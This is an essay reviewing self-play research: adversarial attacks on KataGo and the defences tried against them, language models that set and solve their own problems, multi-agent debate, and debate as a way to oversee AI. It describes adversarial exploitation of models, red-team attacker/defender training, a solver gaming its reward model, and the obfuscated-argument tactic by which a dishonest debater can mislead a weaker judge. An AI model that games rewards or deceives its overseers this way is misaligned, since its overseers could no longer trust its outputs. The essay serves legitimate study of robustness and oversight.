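But the adversary was the same kind of system as KataGo. It used an AlphaZero-style search, learned by gradient descent and had a fixed objective, to win. It could find the weakness because KataGo stayed the same while the adversary trained, and because it started from different weights and so did not have to evaluate the ring as KataGo did. Gradient descent on a fixed objective therefore does not make it impossible to find such errors. If KataGo and its adversary count as a single system, that system found a real error in its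 own play. The failure of ordinary self-play is not enough to show that no such system can truly challenge itself.

People arranged the contest. Wang and colleagues chose to freeze KataGo, and they blocked the passing trick by hand before training found the ring attack. But a league could automate both steps by freezing a player, training an exploiter against it and then training the player against that exploiter. Finding weaknesses doesn't require gradient descent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no gradients or training of its own to search for situations in which a trained player does badly.

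People had done no better at finding this flaw. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. People's advantage seems to be that once they see the attack, they quickly learn to defend against many versions of it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate gradually fell, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

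In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would work. They first examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these hand-made positions. A newly trained ring adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added examples of that attack to the training, but another adversary, which made larger and more elongated rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

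The researchers also found another kind of attack on the December 2023 version. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could immediately take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The adversary uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed dead. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

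The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. To preserve its general skill, KataGo played only 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final KataGo reliably beat the first eight trained adversaries if it had at least a modest amount of search, but the ninth still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, though its training took less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's. The defence had some effect, since this adversary won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

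All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but each variation was partly a new problem for KataGo. In training, it seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without fully learning why a ring can be in danger. This supports a modest version of confinement, in which a network handles situations close to those it trained on but may generalise poorly to others that look similar to us.

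The third defence changed the type of network, in case that was to blame. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might struggle to follow a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. With enough search, the program played at roughly the level of the best human players, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

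The failure of this defence makes self-play a more likely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning discourages exploration. But they do not rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem, and they have not shown that every ring attack would survive a longer arms race. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so faster ways of finding varied attacks might help, as might training with a population of opponents.

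Other researchers have tried networks that combine convolutional layers with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues mention one such hybrid that was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid in games against the original ring adversary. Good results in that test would be only limited evidence of robustness, because KataGo's own defences also stopped the original adversary but failed against retrained ones.

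## Language models that set problems for themselves

A Go program can always train on another game, but a language model in reinforcement learning normally works through problems that people have collected. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have let the model write the problems as well. The model sets a problem as the proposer, and the same model or a copy of it tries to answer as the solver. Training adjusts both roles according to the result. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems.

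A proposer that shares the solver's blind spots is unlikely to generate the problems that would expose them. How serious this is depends largely on what determines whether an answer is right.

### Coding tasks that a computer checks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write and solve small programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and the output the program produces. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 4 into the output 9. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output. In an induction task, it writes the program from a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the program is then tested on examples the solver has not seen.

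The proposer can set a problem without solving it. For a deduction task, it writes only a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The interpreter also rejects programs that don't work and checks the solver's answers. It provides the external signal, because the model chooses the programs but can't change what they output. The model can therefore learn from results it hadn't worked out.

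The solver attempts each proposed task several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always solves, or for one that it never solves, since the solver then has no success to learn from. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so a task solved half the time gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward keeps rising as the solve rate falls, until it drops to zero when the solver never succeeds. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for one success and 0 for none. The proposer therefore does best by staying some distance from impossible tasks. If the solver's true chance of success is s, the average reward with eight attempts is (1 − s) − (1 − s)^8, which is highest when s is about 26%.

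Although every task was about code, training on these tasks raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion weights. The model that already specialised in code gained 15.2 points, and the other gained 10.9. Bigger models also improved more overall, by 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The best results were 1.8 points above those of earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems.

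The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The base models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, so these results don't show that a language model could start from nothing, as AlphaZero did.

### Answers that the model judges itself

For many questions, no program can check the answer. R-Zero, another system from 2025, instead has the solver answer each question several times and uses its most common answer as the answer key, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse*. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. For example, if ten attempts give the answer 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice, s is 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum of 0.5 before the penalty. Training then rewards the solver for answering 12, whether or not 12 is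 correct.

Voting can remove occasional errors. But if a misconception leads the solver to the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, that answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common. The theorems about collapse don't strictly cover R-Zero, because voting changes which outputs the model learns from. But R-Zero is still a closed loop, because once training begins, neither the vote nor anything else adds information from outside the model.

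In Li and colleagues' tests, R-Zero nevertheless raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but by the fifth round the score had fallen back to 42.9. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) avoids the vote by having a model write, in ordinary language, tasks that a program can check, but this again restricts the choice of tasks.

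*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to open-ended instructions, which have no single right answer. A separate network, the reward model, scores each of the solver's answers. The solver's reward is that score, and the proposer's reward rises as the solver's average score falls. The reward model supplies the external signal, since it was trained on preference judgements that people and AI systems had curated together. The training is therefore "data-free" in that it needs no ready-made instructions, but it still depends on human judgement.

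With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when this was plainly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues therefore added another score: a frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the answer addresses it. The proposer and the solver both receive this score, so the proposer no longer benefits from writing nonsense.

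GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of its base model in 40.6% of comparisons. Two equally good models would each win about a third, because ties count separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions achieved 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%. The combined training did worse on one collection of typical chatbot requests, probably because the proposer's requests were more formal.

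One published exchange shows the limits of this kind of judgement. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a scuba tank that holds 12 litres of air. The solver's answer put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the true ratio is about 11. The reward model may have given this answer a low score, but no part of the loop calculates the pressure to check it.

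Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a solver trained with a fixed judge eventually stops improving, because the judge can no longer tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. They therefore train the judge too. Training it on its own ratings could reinforce its biases, so they use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it.

In one kind of pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other kind, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer to the whole task at once. If the judge gives the supposedly better answer a score of a and the other a score of b, training reduces

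log(1 + e^(b − a)).

This is about 0.31 if the better answer is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind.

To check these labels, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. With ties excluded, the solver's answer beat the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The combined answer won 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. It won more than half the time from the fourth round on, and eventually 70–80% of the time. The method depends on the solver becoming good enough at the parts before the judge learns too much from bad labels.

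J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. The average score of J-Zero's solver, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. But the judge began as an existing reward model with 8 billion weights. When this judge was frozen, the scores still reached 52.7 and 16.4, so about four fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three fifths of the gain on open-ended ones didn't require the judge to learn. The reward model had already been trained to judge answers, and most of the improvement seems to depend on this external signal.

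The rest of the gain, which is smaller but more relevant to the premise of shared limits, came from labels the loop produced itself. After enough training, the solver could usually give a better answer by working in parts than by answering all at once, and the judge could learn from the difference. A system can therefore get some useful criticism by comparing answers produced in two ways, without a second source of knowledge.

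On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Li and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the 4-billion-weight model's score from 37.4% to 51.5%. Chu and colleagues report an increase from 51.7% to 55.6% for the same base model. The large difference between the starting scores probably comes from how each group ran the test, such as the instructions it used or the way a program read the answers. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

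### Whether the solver gets beyond its base model

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether self-play lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k for Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion weights and for their base models. On programming problems and the AIME mathematics competition, self-play improved pass@k when k was small. When k was large, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

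Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model still limits what self-play can achieve. Their results are consistent with that, but directly show only that the trained models had no visible advantage over the base model when given many attempts. Other forms of reinforcement learning often make models lose solutions, but the results don't establish that self-play did.

The proposer set harder problems over time. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the base model and the fully trained model try each one eight times. Both models solved fewer of the later tasks. The trained model also wrote longer answers to harder tasks than to easy ones, a tendency that was much weaker in the base model.

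Meanwhile, the entropy of the model's outputs fell, meaning its choices became less varied. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer wasn't trained, perhaps because training only one role changed the shared weights less. Rewarding the proposer most for problems with a 50% solve rate had little effect on entropy and lowered validation accuracy by 2%. Better targeting of difficulty is therefore unlikely to be enough to make self-play produce new solutions.

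Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that self-play can't leave the base model's support. They adapt it from Wu and colleagues' work on the "invisible leash". In their description of training, each update multiplies the probability of an answer by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

new probability = old probability × weight / (sum of old probability × weight over all answers).

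If a solver's answer starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. The same is true of the proposer's questions. The proof is valid, but a standard language model gives every permitted string some probability, so no permitted answer starts at zero. The theorem could rule out solutions only if the developers' settings excluded unlikely tokens whenever the model generated text.

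A second version of the argument concerns very improbable answers. Let M be the total probability of all answers to which the base model gives a probability below some threshold. Training methods usually limit the size of each update, so one update can multiply M by no more than some constant C. Chae and colleagues infer that M will remain negligible. That doesn't follow, because the limit applies to each update separately and M can grow exponentially over many updates. If C is 1.01, M can grow a billionfold in about 2,100 updates.

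The formula also treats every question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on one task can change the probabilities of answers to another, including answers that the model has never produced. A proposer could use this by setting easier tasks that lead towards a hard one. In the Manufactoria experiment, people chose the easier puzzles. The theorem can't show whether a proposer can find suitable ones for itself, so that has to be tested by experiment.

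### Why these systems stall

A proposer can appear inventive while repeatedly setting almost the same problem. One question might ask how many rabbits and chickens make up ten animals with 28 legs, and another how many cars and motorcycles make up ten vehicles with 28 wheels. Both questions reduce to the same two equations, with the answers four and six.

R-Zero's repetition penalty doesn't catch this because it compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. The proposer can therefore return to old questions in later rounds or change the story around the same calculation. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether new questions were equivalent to the most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%, even as the repetition penalty fell.

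R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions. A separate model translates each question into a short program, and another network measures how similar the programs are. The proposer loses reward if a new question requires nearly the same procedure as an old one, and the solver keeps practising some of the old questions so that it doesn't forget them. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-weight model's average score in mathematics reached 52.6 after five rounds, by which time R-Zero had lost nearly all its gain. Without the record, the average was 49.6.

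This supports the critics' suspicion that a model questioning itself tends to return to its own habits. But the same training method did better once the objective penalised those habits. The designers had to notice the problem first, and the penalty relied on two other trained networks, but the system then applied it without further help. Greater variety kept R-Diverse improving for longer but did not correct the misconceptions that a majority vote can reinforce, because R-Diverse still used such votes as its answer key.

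*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general diagnosis. A loop can produce more data without giving the model anything more to learn. Very easy tasks contain little new structure, and very hard ones look like noise to the solver. Absolute Zero's proposer, for instance, tended to write programs that returned their input. One reason may be that a valid but trivial task earns 0 while an invalid one is penalized, which makes trivial tasks safer to propose.

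Liu and colleagues used epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, to measure how much there was to learn from the tasks. Stronger proposers generally wrote tasks with more of it, and induction tasks had much more than deduction or abduction tasks. During repeated self-play, epiplexity fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became more uniform. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is not yet widely validated.

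They propose three conditions for lasting improvement. One is asymmetric co-evolution, which exploits the fact that setting and checking a problem can be much easier than solving it. A proposer can multiply 61 by 53 and give the solver the product, 3,233, to factorise. The solver has to search for the factors, but the verifier can check its answer with one multiplication. A model can therefore set itself problems that it can't yet solve and still check the answers. The difficulty must suit the solver, because it would learn nothing from failing to factorise a number with hundreds of digits. The proposer and verifier must also gain the solver's new abilities, or they will fall behind.

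The other conditions are growing capacity and active information seeking. If the tasks become more complex, the model may need more weights or more time to reason about each one. It also needs to look for outside information that addresses its current weaknesses, such as documents on a subject where it keeps making mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the model will exhaust what it can learn from them.

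Some systems already use external signals. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training. It also describes SPICE, whose proposer bases questions and answers on documents from a large collection. A document can supply the answer to a question, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning about the question is sound.

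The argument that two copies of a model can overcome their shared limits is strongest for asymmetric co-evolution, in which one copy has an easier job than the other. The copies can then teach each other something even if they have identical knowledge. This works best when answers can be checked reliably, as in factorisation. If both copies hold the same false belief about history, having different roles does not help them notice it.

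It is less clear that a system needs the other two conditions. AlphaZero surpassed the best chess programs with a network of fixed size and no outside information beyond the rules, although those rules provide a vast supply of positions to learn from. J-Zero improved for ten rounds without a larger solver or new documents. But its solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 150 in total, so J-Zero may not have run long enough to stall.

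### Models as direct opponents

A language model can also play games against itself instead of setting problems. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The rules of the games provide the external signal, as in chess. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SPIRAL raised the 4-billion-weight model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 47.0, slightly above Absolute Zero's 46.4. This suggests that practice against an opponent can help with tasks outside the game, though some of the gain may again come from giving answers in a better form.

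Safety training can also use two opposing roles. An attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful answer, and a defender learns to refuse them. Because both keep learning, the defender faces changing attacks instead of a fixed list. Chae and colleagues list this among the uses of self-play that have shown promise.

A defender that refused everything would never lose, so the training also has to reward helpful answers to harmless requests. It also has to rely on some judgement of what is harmful, because no set of rules can define harm as clearly as the rules of chess define checkmate. If the judge is a model that doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm, training won't reward the attacker for finding it or the defender for avoiding it. The weakness could persist, much as KataGo's did.

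*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing a judge by using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Since the memory holds both instructions and data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own.

GPT-4.1 mini writes and revises the warriors, and a simulator runs the battles. The system sorts the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one of each type. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive and later lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, the results were worse.

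On average, a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then ran 1,000 rounds of changes and selection against each human warrior separately. Together, the resulting programs beat or drew with 96% of the human warriors, but a typical one did so against only 28%, since most were specialized to beat a particular opponent.

Each new warrior then had to fight the earlier winners from its own line. Over successive rounds, the warriors did better against human-written programs they had not trained against, and one of the strongest warriors beat 80% of those programs. Fighting up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%, as one would expect, since old opponents had also helped in AlphaStar's league.

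The language model's weights never changed, so the result is not evidence that gradient descent can take a model beyond its data. It does show that a system containing a model can find solutions the model would not usually produce, since the simulator can keep rare improvements and return them to the model to build on. It is harder to say how much the selection contributed, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with taking the best of up to eight independent attempts, whereas each evolved warrior was the product of 1,000 rounds of changes. A fairer control would give the model 1,000 independent attempts.

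Warriors from separate runs also became slightly more alike in how they performed against different opponents, though their code remained about as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because the game rewards certain general strategies. The varied code fits that explanation better than it fits one based on the habits of the language model, which was the same in every run. AlphaZero similarly rediscovered common human chess openings.

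## Debate between models

A simulator can determine which of two Core War programs won, but not which of two arguments about medicine or history is sound. Researchers still have language models argue with one another, in two practices both called "debate". In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers and then revise their own, with the aim of reaching better answers. In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides to help a judge, usually weaker than they are, find the truth.

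### Discussion compared with a vote

Multi-agent debate usually ends with a vote among the participants, so if five copies of a model do better than one, the improvement may come from the vote and not from the discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this by comparing debates with a vote on the answers each copy gave before reading the others'. They used five copies of a small model and seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense.

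One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, answered 72.1% of the questions correctly on average. The best form of debate reached 73.8%, and the vote reached 76.9%. Longer debates did worse. When every copy read all the others' answers, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

The vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate 76%. In nearly a quarter of the arithmetic questions, the right answer apparently had the most votes at first but lost its lead during the discussion. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the vote stayed about two points ahead of the best debate even without arithmetic. In these averages, debate was at best about as good as voting, even though a two-round debate needs three times as many answers.

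### Why counting answers doesn't help on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model of debate. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the copy draws its probabilities. After each round, every copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy, including itself, that gave that answer.

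Suppose that five copies each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with a probability of 0.6. If c of the five answers are right, a copy's belief in the right answer becomes

(3 + c) / 10.

This is 0.8 if all five copies were right and 0.3 if none was. On average c is 3, so the expected belief is still 0.6. A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the copies whose answers that copy reads.

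In this example, a majority vote is right more often than a single copy. The majority of five independent copies is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. If the five copies debate for one round before voting, they are right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than without the debate. Debate leaves the average belief unchanged, but every copy has now seen the same five answers, so a bad first round makes them all more likely to be wrong.

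As with R-Zero's answer key, voting amplifies whichever answer the model favours, even a wrong one. If each copy had only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among five would be right 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them. In a real debate, one copy might point out a wrong sign in a calculation that four others got wrong. Its answer should then outweigh the other four, but in the theorem it counts as only one. The theorem therefore leaves out the weighing of reasons, which supporters of debate expect to help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem also leaves out the effects of the order in which a model reads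 the answers and of the model's own reflection.

Small models nevertheless behaved much as the theorem predicts. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, so the copies abandoned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Whether other models, or better-trained ones, would do the same remains open.

In another of their experiments, the experimenters stopped a copy from changing its answer once it was right, which they could do only because they knew the answers. The average for Qwen2.5-7B after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. This suggests that right answers often came up during the discussions but the copies failed to recognise or keep them.

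The researchers also tried rules that don't require knowing the correct answer. Under one, a copy kept its answer if the majority agreed with it. Under another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the best debates to about 76%, just below the majority vote that the rules imitate.

### Varied answers and stated confidence

One proposed improvement is to start the debate from more varied answers. Zhu and colleagues had a model write ten answers, then selected five to include as many different ones as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91%. The increase is surprisingly large, because the selected sets averaged only 0.16 more distinct answers, so about three quarters of the additional answers would have to be correct.

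Selecting for variety changes where a debate starts, but the copies' beliefs still form a martingale afterwards. It can also lower the share of right answers at the start. Suppose eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways. A random five will contain four right answers on average, while the most varied five will contain three, so copies that only count answers would do worse. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps excludes such cases by assuming that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed as those with fewer. In their data, the correlation between variety and the benefit of debate was 0.07 for one model and 0.02 for another, so variety accounted for less than 1% of the variation in benefit.

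Giving the copies different roles may also vary their answers. When Choi and colleagues told copies to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist and so on, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On school mathematics, the vote still scored higher, with 93.7% to debate's 89.0%.

Stating confidence can change the outcome more fundamentally, by raising the expected belief in the right answer. Suppose the copies in the example with weights of 3 and 2 state how sure they are, and wrong answers count half as much as right ones because the copies that gave them were less sure. The expected belief after one round is then about 0.66 instead of 0.6. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right.

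Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the stated confidence more accurate. Apart from scaling factors, the reward for stating a confidence of w is log w if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.9 therefore earns −0.11 when the answer is right and −2.30 when it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 0.6. The training also rewarded right answers, so the copies learned to use one another's confidence.

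Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.3% across six benchmarks with ordinary debate, 74.3% with a vote, and 76.0% with both varied starting answers and training to state its confidence. A version trained to choose the best answer in a discussion without stating its confidence averaged 74.0%, so the confidence scores seem to have helped beyond the effect of the extra training.

### Training a model to compare arguments

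*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the missing weighing of reasons back into the theory. After reading the discussion, each copy adds its own weight to the answers, which the paper calls the copy's private critique. If the critique puts more weight on the right answer than the copy's existing belief does, the copy's expected belief in that answer rises.

In the running example, suppose the critique adds a total weight of 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer. The expected weight on that answer is then 7.6 out of 12, with 3 from the starting belief, 3 from the five copies' answers and 1.6 from the critique. The belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63. A second critique with the same advantage would add only about 0.02, because the total weight would by then be 19.

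The votes also add less information as the copies read the same discussion and become more alike. In the theory's bound on errors, N copies whose answers have a correlation of ρ count as about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five copies with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7. Together, these effects may explain why some debates improve at first and then get worse.

To make private critiques more informative, Liu and colleagues had a model solve each training problem several times. They then showed it two of its own solutions, usually one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and asked it to solve the problem again. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer in both rounds.

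The researchers tested Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of mathematics problems, using five copies of the model and one round of debate. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averaged 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% with debate. After training on its own disagreements, it averaged 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% with debate. The gain from debate thus rose from −0.6 to +4.9 points, but with a smaller model it rose only from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

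This result is evidence against a strong version of the claim that copies of a model share the same limits. All five copies had the same weights, yet each could learn something from the others' reasoning. A single model can produce both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and it may be easier to tell them apart than to find the right one every time. But the model learned to tell them apart by training on verified answers, which are an external signal. A larger vote was also a strong alternative to debate. The same trained model averaged 65.0% by voting among 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four answers per problem on the other set, whereas the debate used ten answers per problem.

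### Two theories of when debate helps

An earlier theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict the martingale result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In Hu's theory, each response is evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct way to understand the problem. If at least one early response fits the true concept much better than any other, discussion spreads that response's influence and can outperform a vote.

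The theories differ in how much weight a single response can have. Suppose two concepts seem equally likely at first. Four responses are each 1.2 times as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one, and a fifth is ten times as likely under the right one. Together, the responses favour the right concept by 10 / 1.2⁴, or about 4.8 to 1. If the copies only count answers, the wrong concept wins four to one.

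Yoa and colleagues conclude that both theories can be correct, each under its own conditions. Discussion among similar copies that treat all answers alike neither helps nor hurts on average, while discussion that includes a recognisably good response helps. However, a wrong argument that looks ten times as convincing would have just as much influence as a correct one that looks equally convincing. Hu's theory, as Yoa and colleagues present it, guarantees improvement only under the assumption that the strongest early evidence points to the truth.

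They built a system on this idea, in which one copy answers alone and consults others only if it gave low probability to some part of its answer or was undecided between several options. The first adviser tries to find fault with the answer, and a later one offers support. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% in ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote of seven and 87.2% with this system, which used about a tenth as much text as the ordinary debate. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system improved on a single answer by only 1.2 points.

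Consulting others only when in doubt saves effort but misses confident mistakes. In the researchers' test of the probability measure, even the most confident answers were wrong 14.5% of the time. An outside challenge would be most useful for these errors, but the system doesn't trigger one unless its other measure of doubt is high.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Training rewards each debater for winning, and they hoped that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

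This hope depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a 100-step calculation is correct. The debater has to make all 100 steps look right, but an opponent only has to point to one that is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. If it is too complicated to check, the debaters can divide it into smaller steps and repeat the process. If they divide claims into ten parts at each of ten levels, the full argument would contain 10 billion small claims, but the judge would need to check only one.

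The two debaters can be copies of the same model, as in asymmetric co-evolution, because one has an easier job than the other. But the opponent must be able to find the flaw, and a debater can deliberately make it hard to find. In an obfuscated argument, the debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one subclaim is false, without being able to tell which. If one of 100 subclaims is false, a random guess finds it 1% of the time.

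If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, liars can win with tangled ones. Distrusting every long argument doesn't solve this, because some long arguments are sound and honest debaters would lose whenever the truth is complicated.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of trying to find the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that its probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

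Suppose the estimator suspects a flaw in the 100 subclaims but doesn't know where it is. It can give each subclaim a probability of 99%. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. A dishonest prover then has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

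The example also shows that a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the verdict. If the estimator had said 99.9%, the chance that all the subclaims are true would have been about 90%. The estimator may be unable to judge such small differences, so the method assumes stability, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one.

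### Experiments with judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a long passage. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judge could not. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

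Part of this gain probably came from the quotations, which told the judge what was in the passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. On these tasks the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage on these tasks over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate also did not consistently help judges do better than when they answered the questions directly.

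Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is 0.375.

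Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often.

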